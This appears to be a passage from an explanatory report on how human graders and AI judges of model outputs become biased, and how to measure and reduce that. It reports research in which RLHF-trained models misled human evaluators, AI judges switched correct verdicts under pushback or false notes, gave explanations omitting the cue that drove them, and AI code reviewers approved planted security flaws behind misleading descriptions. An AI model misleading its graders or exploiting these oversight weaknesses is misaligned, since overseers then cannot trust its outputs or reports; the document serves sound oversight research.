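In the log of lookups, across the three versions of the prompt, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it. All 16 missed errors came from reviews that never looked at such a line. The expert's note in the experiment by Brown and colleagues mostly had a different effect, since the Claude judges there often found the right answer and then abandoned it. A claim about the model's general record seems to have led to less checking, while a claim about the particular output more often led the judge to abandon what it had found. But the two experiments used different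 tasks and models, so the wording of the claim may not explain the difference.

A warning didn't solve the problem. In the third version of the prompt, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer still made 7.0 fewer lookups than when it was given the true rate, and wrong figures remained in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

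The experiment tested only one reviewer model and used planted errors, which may be easier to catch than natural ones. The prompt also stated the costs, so the reviewer may have been following instructions more than forming an expectation. An AI judge that isn't told the costs might react less to a stated error rate, or in a less orderly way. The reviewer could also correct the brief, whereas many graders can only pass or fail an output.

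Lijo also found a case in which checking was wasted. Without planted errors, the drafting model made no mistakes in 140 briefs. The reviewer, told nothing about the drafter, checked every line of 20 of those briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone. The 140 correct briefs put the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, under the break-even point of 4.5%, so a firm with these costs could have skipped the review.

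### The low-prevalence effect

People also check less when errors are rare. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other items, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice hazards that have become rare.

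People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, but at these error rates they would miss far fewer in total across the same number of images. With a prevalence of 50%, 10,000 images would contain 5,000 targets, and people would miss 350 of them. With a prevalence of 1%, the images would contain 100 targets, and people would miss 30.

Lijo's formula produces the same pattern even when the grader knows the true error rate and spends the optimal time checking. Missed errors stay at q† of all outputs, so the grader misses q†/q of the flawed ones. With the costs used earlier, the grader would miss 1.7% of flawed outputs at a prevalence of 50%, 8.5% at 10% and 42% at 2%. A miss rate that rises as errors become rarer therefore doesn't prove carelessness. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives the example of lions in Minneapolis, which are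 too rare to be worth much effort to look for. Bombs in luggage are rare too, but missing one does so much harm that checking is worthwhile at a far lower prevalence.

Sensible checking, like accurate beliefs about the source, can exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose one model makes errors in 10% of its outputs and another in 2%. A well-informed grader who follows the formula misses errors in 0.85% of outputs from each model, and so reports error rates of 9.15% and 1.15%. The first model then appears to make errors about eight times as often as the second, when it actually makes them five times as often. Spending the same time on both models' outputs would make the comparison fairer.

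More graders don't always solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labeling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and that combining several people's answers usually reduced misses. But in one experiment where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and adding more answers didn't help. When people make mistakes independently, a majority vote reduces misses only if each person misses fewer than half of the targets. If five people each miss 40%, the majority misses about 32%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 68%.

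### Why people miss rare targets

Most experiments suggest that people raise their criterion when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence than at medium prevalence, and sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, a sign of publication bias. The researchers also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because of missing data.

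A higher criterion could mean that people want more evidence before they report a target, or that they give up sooner. The grader described earlier, who passed a quarter of the outputs unread, appeared to have both a higher criterion and a lower sensitivity. If people were only giving up sooner, then, their sensitivity should also have fallen. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable reduction, but their interval allows for a modest one.

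Eye-tracking studies found both problems. People often never looked directly at the rare target, and when they did, they were more likely to reject it than when targets were common. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people searching a constantly changing display. This task had no separate images to give up on early, and the researchers concluded that early quitting didn't account for the effect there. Early quitting could still contribute when a grader can close one brief and open the next.

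Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, proposed that many misses are key-press mistakes. People who repeatedly find no target start to answer quickly, and sometimes press the usual key just as they notice one. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. A grader clicking through hundreds of short outputs could easily make the same mistake, but the explanation fits less well when a grader spends ten minutes on a brief.

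More recently, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that people miss rare targets mainly because they are bored. Sixty people searched for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays each, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target. They still conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect, because the competing statistical models fitted almost equally well.

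The misses may also have caused some of the reports of mind wandering. Low prevalence clearly increased reported mind wandering on displays with a target, but not on displays without one, which made up 90% of the low-prevalence task. If long runs of empty displays bored people, the increase should have appeared on those displays too. Finding a target may have made people more likely to say they had been concentrating. Missing one would then raise the reported rate of mind wandering, even if their attention had been the same.

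Feedback also matters, and graders often get little of it. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion rose more when people learned after each display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present. Several recent experiments found little or no low-prevalence effect without feedback, though Dewis and colleagues did find one without it.

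When the task is to sort items into categories, the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who received no feedback began to include milder cases in a category as it became rarer. Similarly, if one-sided outlooks become rare, a grader who decides whether outlooks are "balanced" may start failing some that would have passed a month earlier.

### Passing a test that misses the defect

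A grader can also spend time checking the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, the defect was silent, meaning the code was wrong but passed the test. The researchers told participants that the test covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right.

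Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In the other 43 they submitted faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. A firm that rechecked only the outputs its graders felt unsure about would have missed most of these errors.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Repairing a defect takes time, so this doesn't prove that more checking would have helped. The kind of check seems to have mattered more. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required test. In 23 tasks they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks they tested a specific requirement,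 and in 35 of those the result was enough to expose the defect. Participants recognized the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other means.

One task shows why a generic check can fail. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To design that test, the participant had to consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

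After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to do an extra check. Their checks exposed the defect more often, and they recognized it more often when they saw it. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Programming skill also seemed to matter, since beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

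A visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but those 11 tasks came from only six people, and they call the result suggestive.

Fading alertness doesn't fully explain the drop. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same set of tasks. If the failure had made them careful and the effect had worn off, they should have returned to about that rate, not fallen to 9%. One correct task might have made them more trusting than they were at the start, but with so few participants, chance more likely exaggerated the drop.

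The experiment can't show how much the passing test misled people, because nobody saw the same defective code without it. The stakes may also have mattered, since one participant reported making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. This fits Lijo's formula, under which people should make less effort when a missed error has minor consequences.

Omissions are especially hard to check for because nothing in the text points to them. A grader could confirm every figure in a brief and never notice that it leaves out a lawsuit. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical notes overlooked missing information. The researchers changed what the judge checked, how it answered, how many votes it got and how the prompt was worded, and had software rewrite the prompt. Each change affected how readily the judge flagged notes, but none made it usefully better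 at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, about the same share as for factual errors. The tasks differed, so this is only a rough comparison with AI judges.

### More errors without less effort

Graders can become less accurate even when they work just as hard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They trained the story model in two ways, with one reward based on judgments of similar answers and another based on general preferences. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program,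 without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

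After the training, people approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Graders used the full three minutes on the story answers both before and after the training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer afterward (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. This isn't distortion as defined here, because the outputs had changed, but it does show that time spent is a poor measure of how well someone has checked.

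The programming task suggests why the extra effort didn't help. Graders usually tested a program with a few simple inputs, and the training had rewarded the model for passing each program's two simplest tests, so its faulty programs often passed every test the graders wrote. The programs were also harder to read, which made graders rely on testing even more. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the one written before training passed 58.3%, but only the one written before training failed a grader's test.

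Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that much of this result came from faults in the training setup. They report that the training cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, didn't see the stories. The model therefore had no way to learn the right answer and could improve its score only by sounding more convincing.

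They corrected these faults for the general-reward version of the story task and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had previously left accuracy roughly unchanged. They didn't rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, they found that the setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

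This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It has much less bearing on the findings about graders, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study. Graders in the original experiment approved more wrong outputs while working at least as hard. With ten minutes and a few simple tests, they were poorly equipped to catch misleading programs, whatever had made the programs misleading.

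## How to detect and measure a distorted grader

The time graders spend and the confidence they report are poor signs of how well they have checked. Asking graders to explain their verdicts is also an unreliable way to detect distortion, because people often don't know what influenced them and sometimes explain choices they never made.

### Choice blindness

In a psychology experiment, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

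*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI outputs. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of responses and chose the better one. For half of the pairs, the next page showed the chosen response again and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the one they had selected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One person had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page showed the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

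The 91% figure overstates how often people were fooled. Only 42 of the 200 written reasons clearly drew on the swapped response. Another 69 fitted the response the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either. Some people probably remembered their choice and wrote about it without reading the page closely. In a questionnaire afterward, nine people described the swapping even though they hadn't objected to any of their own swaps.

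The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why a grader reached a verdict. It doesn't show that 91% of preferences are arbitrary. Nobody swaps responses in ordinary grading, so the grader's original choice is the one recorded.

Wu then tested 15 AI judges on 200 pairs of responses each. After a judge chose a response and gave its reasons, the experimenter calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The judges could still read their first answers. When those answers contained only the choice, without reasons, four judges accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six judges still caught nearly every false claim.

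Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the judge's choice correctly but argued for the other response, the typical judge switched in 91% of cases, much as judges did in the earlier experiments on pushback. An auditor who asks an AI judge to defend its verdict may therefore change the verdict just by sounding doubtful.

### Wrong labels that accuracy hides

A distorted verdict can also go unnoticed after it enters training. Developers train reward models on people's choices, and those models score outputs during training. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a set of 160,800 pairs and trained two small reward models on the altered set.

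Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on a separate test by only 0.9 percentage points, but it changed which response the model preferred in about 11% of the test pairs. About 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so most of the changes canceled out in the accuracy score, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed them.

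The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A smaller gap can mean that the model is less confident, so it doesn't prove that the model chooses worse. But Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses. A model trained with half of the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, did no better than picking at random. The scores it gave its picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from, which would have looked like progress.

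Wrong labels did more damage on close calls. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs had the largest gaps. Close calls are also where a cue can influence a grader most. Wu reversed these labels deliberately, so the experiment does not estimate how many labels are wrong in real training data.

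### Cues that explanations leave out

An AI judge usually writes an explanation with its verdict, so a developer might search the explanations for signs of bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* measures how well this would work by counting how often explanations mention the label attached to a response. Each judge compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, then compared them again with the labels swapped. The table shows some of the results. The shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first response.

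| Judge and label | Material | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, new or old | Stories | 71 points toward "new" | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 points toward "educated" | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B, new or old | Factual answers | 37 points toward "new" | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, Black or White author | Factual answers | 3 points toward "White" | 46% |

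Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on a label that its explanations never mentioned. Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although this label had almost no effect on its choices. Searching the explanations would have missed the larger bias and flagged the smaller one, which could easily be chance. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, found that judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

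The judges may have left the label out of their explanations because they were following the prompt, not because they were hiding anything. The prompt told them to consider qualities such as correctness and clarity, and to give their choice first and a brief reason second. As a further check, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes comparing a judge's explanations with and without labels, even when its verdict stays the same. A changed explanation could show that a label affects the judge's account of an output before it affects the result.

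### Paired tests

Changing the cue is more reliable than asking the grader about it. In a paired test, an AI judge grades the same output with and without the cue, and the experimenter counts the verdicts that change. The verdict shift rate measures how often verdicts change overall, the harmful flip rate measures how often verdicts that were correct without the cue change, and the helpful flip rate measures how often verdicts that were wrong without it change.

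The figures from *The Judge Who Never Admits* in the table above are net shifts, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that changes many verdicts without favoring either side would therefore show little net shift.

Suppose an AI judge grades 200 briefs, first without a cue and then after reading a colleague's praise for the model. The praise changes 24 verdicts from fail to pass and 8 from pass to fail. The verdict shift rate is 32/200, or 16%, and the net shift is 16/200, or 8 points toward passing. If the praise had no consistent effect, each of the 32 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

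(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8.0

A value this large would occur by chance about 5 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.005). The formula omits the 168 unchanged verdicts because they contain no information about direction. With 16 flips each way, the verdict shift rate would still be 16%, but the statistic would be zero.

The test shows that praise made the judge more lenient, but as *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) points out, comparing a judge with its own earlier verdicts measures stability rather than correctness. Suppose the firm checks every brief and finds that the judge was right about 160 of them without the praise. The flips divide as follows:

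| Change | Flawed briefs | Sound briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Fail to pass | 18 harmful | 6 helpful |
| Pass to fail | 6 helpful | 2 harmful |

The harmful flip rate is 20/160, or 12.5%, and the helpful flip rate is 12/40, or 30%. The number of correct verdicts still falls from 160 to 152, because the judge started with more correct verdicts than incorrect ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies McNemar's test to harmful and helpful flips. In this example, the test gives (20 − 12)²/32 = 2.0 and a p of about 0.16. The firm would have good evidence that praise makes the judge lenient, but only weak evidence that it makes the judge less accurate.

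A measure of a cue's effect on a grader's accuracy should count both harmful and helpful changes in judgment, unless the cue will appear only where it misleads. In the expert-note experiment by Brown and colleagues, notes that contradicted Claude Opus 4.7 changed its judgment from right to wrong 287 times and from wrong to right 150 times in about 980 runs. The harmful changes alone would have lowered its accuracy by 29 percentage points, but the net drop was 14.

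Noise can produce flips without any cue. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated identical comparisons with GPT-4o mini and found flip rates from 0% to 46%, depending on the question. If a judge has a 10% chance of a wrong verdict on each output every time it runs, then on a second run 10% of its correct verdicts become wrong and 90% of its wrong verdicts become right. These would look like harmful and helpful flip rates, even though no cue was present.

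An experimenter can reduce this problem by running each prompt several times and taking the majority verdict. With three runs, the imaginary judge's error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. The experimenter can also run the prompt without the cue a second time and count how many verdicts flip anyway. Repeated runs don't add new outputs, so grading 200 briefs five times each gives 200 comparisons for McNemar's test, not 1,000.

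A paired test can find only the distortions somebody thinks to test for. *BiasScope* (2026) notes that most existing tests confirm biases researchers already knew about. A judge could show no reaction to praise, author names or earlier scores and still react to a file name that nobody thought to change.

### Planted errors

An experimenter can measure how many mistakes a grader misses by planting known errors in sound outputs. The altered outputs give the grader's hit rate, and the unaltered ones give its false alarm rate. Without the false alarm rate, a grader that flags everything would get a perfect score.

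*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 papers and tested several AI reviewing systems. All of the systems missed the same 7 errors and struggled to detect omissions. But the test didn't measure false alarms, so it can't show whether the system that caught the most errors was the best reviewer or just raised the most objections. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a more complete design, in which the AI reviewer reads a clean copy of each paper and three altered copies. Each altered copy generally contains four errors, one each in the mathematics, the numbers, the citations and the general content, and the errors range from subtle to blatant. Spreading the errors over three copies keeps each copy closer to a normal paper and avoids making errors so common that a grader becomes unusually alert.

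Experimenters can also use planted errors to find out which parts of an output a judge checks. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) separately altered the reasoning and the final answers of 720 math solutions. A judge that rejects a solution with faulty steps but a correct answer must have assessed the steps.

The grader should list the errors it finds, because an overall mark can hide them. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven AI graders marked a project and copies of it that each contained one planted error. The original averaged 95%, and only replacing the real data with random numbers lowered the mark substantially. A headline that stated the wrong main finding had little effect on the mark, either because the graders missed it or perhaps because they noticed it and deducted very little.

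Planted errors can be much easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about databases and uses fixed rules and an AI judge to decide which answers are too unreliable to show. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The system withheld every answer with an error that the fixed rules covered, such as a reference to a table that didn't exist. For the kinds that depended on the AI judge, it withheld 70% to 90%. But it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

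Even that figure overstates how well the system worked, because it also withheld 35.7% of correct answers. It was only slightly more likely to withhold a wrong answer than a right one. However, another AI model had labeled the answers as right or wrong, and when the researchers rebuilt this labeling system and ran it again, it reclassified 114 of the roughly 400 "wrong" answers as right. Some of the wrong answers that the system seemed to miss may therefore have been right.

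Real errors are probably harder to detect than planted ones. An experimenter who plants an error usually starts with a correct answer and breaks it. A model's own errors are often ones it would rate as plausible, and a similar AI judge may rate them as plausible too. A firm can make the test more realistic by using mistakes its models have actually made, though it will have only the mistakes that somebody caught.

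### Correcting a score

Once a firm knows a grader's hit rate and false alarm rate, it can estimate how many outputs in a batch are really flawed. Suppose a grader flags 60% of flawed outputs and 7% of sound ones, and it flags 20% of a new batch. The flags come from both kinds of output:

flagged share = hit rate × flawed share + false alarm rate × (1 − flawed share)

Solving for the flawed share gives

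flawed share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.20 − 0.07) / (0.60 − 0.07) ≈ 25%

In a batch of 1,000, this means about 245 flawed outputs. The grader would flag 147 of them, plus 53 of the 755 sound ones, for a total of 200. The correction estimates only the number of flawed outputs and can't identify the 98 that the grader missed.

The raw count can also be too high. If only 5% of the batch were flawed, this grader would flag nearly 10%, because most of its flags would be false alarms. At about 15%, its misses and false alarms would cancel out.

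Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the firm measured those rates on 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, a simple version of their method gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 34% for the batch of 1,000. Grading a million outputs instead would narrow it only to about 16% to 33%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so the firm would gain more by checking the grader on additional sound outputs.

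Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. The correction brought an AI judge's estimates of six models' win rates close to the rates from human votes. But none of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough to fully justify the method, because using the same number of human labels without the judge would have given a more precise estimate.

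The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the new batch as in the test. The share of flawed outputs can change as long as those rates don't, but people often miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The assumption can also fail if the test uses planted errors that are easier to catch than real ones. If the grader catches 80% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, the formula puts the share of flawed outputs at 0.13/0.73, or 18%, when the true share is 25%.

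A distortion also breaks the assumption, because it changes the grader's error rates. Suppose the firm tests a grader without any cues, and the grader then hears praise for the model before grading the batch. Its hit rate falls to 50% and its false alarm rate to 4%, so it flags about 15% of the batch instead of 20%. The correction, still using the old rates, then gives 16% instead of 25%. The raw figure has fallen by about 5 points and the corrected one by about 9, because the formula divides any change in the raw figure by 0.53, the difference between the old hit and false alarm rates. With a poor grader, this difference is smaller and the magnification is greater. If the grader flags sound and flawed outputs equally often, the difference is zero and no correction is possible.

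A judge whose error rates differ between models can reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, and 33 points lower after those verdicts were corrected with one set of error rates for both models. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and did considerably better with Qwen's.

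Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that did better starts with accuracy on a human-checked sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that figure, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal and the judge's error rates for them looked similar, yet the standard correction still put Gemma 9 points behind.

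Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with uncertainty intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are high or clearly differ between models. A firm that suspects a distortion should also measure the rates while showing the grader the same names, notes and earlier scores that will appear in the real batch.

### Regression models of graders

When several graders score several models, a firm can estimate the graders' habits and the models' quality at the same time. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, do this with regression, which divides each score into contributions from different sources. In simplified form:

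score = average + grader's leniency + model's quality + grader's bias toward that model

Researchers can add terms for the question and the length of the answer to a statistical model of a grader's scores. The model treats scores from 1 to 10 as ordered categories, so the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. It also gives a range of plausible values for each term.

In one example, two AI judges from different model families score outputs from both families. The leniency term captures how strict a judge is with all outputs, and the bias term captures any generosity it shows only to its own family. In another example, graders agree poorly by the usual measure. Removing each grader's average leniency raises their agreement substantially, which shows that most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness rather than noise. Dubois and colleagues simulated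 the data for all of these examples, so the examples show how the method works, not how common such biases are. A later version of the framework, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also uses simulated examples.

Regression can't separate quality from a bias that every grader shares. Suppose two models both deserve a 6, but the first has a famous name and every grader gives it an extra point. The scores are 7 and 6, which are also the scores unbiased graders would give if the first model were better by one point. More scores from the same graders won't help, because they would be the same in either case.

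The software will still produce an answer, because it has to make some assumption, such as that the graders' biases average out to zero. A trusted reference can replace that assumption. If an expert who doesn't know the models' names gives both a 6, the firm can attribute the extra point to the graders. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating human scores as a kind of ground truth, but seeing the famous name may bias human graders too. In that case, the regression measures only how the AI judges differ from biased people.

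A firm can estimate a cue's effect without a reference by showing the cue to a random half of the graders and adding a term for it to the regression. The firm then learns how far the cue moves the scores, but not which scores are right.

### Agreement between graders

Agreement between graders has the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine AI judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer from 100 people as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if they had made their mistakes independently, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

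The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. A third of the items were among those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's poor performance.

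Kohli didn't give the judges any cues. A cue that every grader sees could lead even independent graders to make the same mistake, which would make them seem more reliable. Suppose each grader has a 30% chance of passing a certain flawed brief, and hearing about the model's fifty correct briefs raises this to 90%. The chance that two graders agree would rise from 58% to 82%, and nearly all of that agreement would be on the wrong verdict. If the firm told only half of its graders about the fifty briefs, it would see a pass rate of 90% in that half and 30% in the other.

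## Conditions that make grading more accurate

The simplest way to stop a colleague's praise from affecting a grader's verdict is to keep the grader from hearing it. But the grader still needs the information required to check the output, such as a company's filing when grading a brief about that company. The grader also needs the relevant skills, since someone who can't calculate a growth rate will miss an error in one whether or not they heard the praise.

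### Blinding

Blinding graders means hiding information that could shape their expectations or motives. For the brief, the firm would remove the model's name, any earlier scores and any mention of a launch. Graders who don't know which model wrote the brief can't favor their own team's model. The best evidence about people comes from the medical trials described earlier, where treatments seemed more beneficial when the assessors weren't blinded.

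Good intentions are not enough to make grading accurate. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in the legal system, argues that people can't remove a bias by willpower and sometimes strengthen it by trying. Experience doesn't protect them either, and may make them rely more on what they expect to see. Yet more than 40% of requests to fingerprint examiners include the suspect's criminal history, which has no bearing on whether two prints match.

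Blinding graders to which model wrote an output is easy when the model's name is in a separate field that software can hide. It is harder when the output itself contains clues. A grader may recognize a model from its writing style, and an AI judge may find its own text familiar even without a label.

### Removing misleading text or warning about it

AI code reviewers usually see a developer's description of a change as well as the code. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested two such reviewers on changes that put 33 known security flaws back into real projects, with descriptions that made the changes look safe. The reviewers approved 32 of them. When the description was removed, the reviewers caught 16 of the 32 flaws, and removing the other accompanying text, such as the commit message, led them to catch 12 more. They approved the remaining four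 changes even without any misleading text, so those failures had another cause.

With only the description removed, Claude Code caught 12 of the 17 flaws it had missed, but CodeRabbit caught only 4 of 15. A firm that hides a model's name at the top of a page should therefore check that it doesn't also appear in a file name or a comment.

Warning a grader not to rely on a piece of text takes less work than redacting it, but results have been mixed. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found that asking AI reviewers to ignore everything except the code didn't stop misleading context from hiding flaws. However, Alexopoulos and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, gave GitHub Copilot a similar instruction, and it then detected the flaw in all 12 cases where it had previously approved the change or given an unclear answer. They repeated only the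 reviews that had failed, so a second attempt might have caught some of those flaws without the instruction. In other tasks, one-line warnings helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 resist false expert notes but didn't stop another AI reviewer from skipping its checks.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) shows how a warning can look effective by chance. Liu and Gao asked AI models whether functions in C and C++ programs were vulnerable, and gave them notes from software that analyzes code without running it. Some notes were false assurances, such as a claim that the code checks a value before using it. One model, deepseek-chat, detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances.

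The researchers first tried four ways of presenting the notes. The best one recast each assurance as a claim to verify, and detection with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On a new set of functions, the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Picking the best of four methods on a single set of functions had probably exaggerated its effect. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note gave an uncertain gain of 11 points. Printing the line of code that a note cited made no difference, even when the line contradicted the note.

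### Checking claims in a separate step

A more successful method checked the notes before the main review. In the first call, the model compared each note with the code and quoted the line that confirmed or contradicted it. In the second call, the model reviewed the function using the confirmed notes and a separate list of the contradicted ones. Liu and Gao finalized this method before testing it once on new functions. Deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% when the notes contained false assurances, and its accuracy didn't change when the notes were true.

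The method doubles the number of calls and doesn't help every model equally. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, though either change could be due to chance.

Hiding the contradicted notes helped less than listing them as contradicted. A refuted assurance that line 12 checks the value is evidence of a likely flaw, and deleting the note removes that evidence. Deleting all the assurances in advance also failed to restore detection when they were false. The researchers had replaced true warnings about the same lines with the false assurances, so some of the original drop in detection probably came from the missing warnings, which deletion couldn't bring back.

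The separate check also makes mistakes. When asked to verify notes, deepseek-chat rejected 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones, but it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. A firm could use such a check to test reassuring claims, but shouldn't use it to dismiss warnings.

### Judging first and seeing the context later

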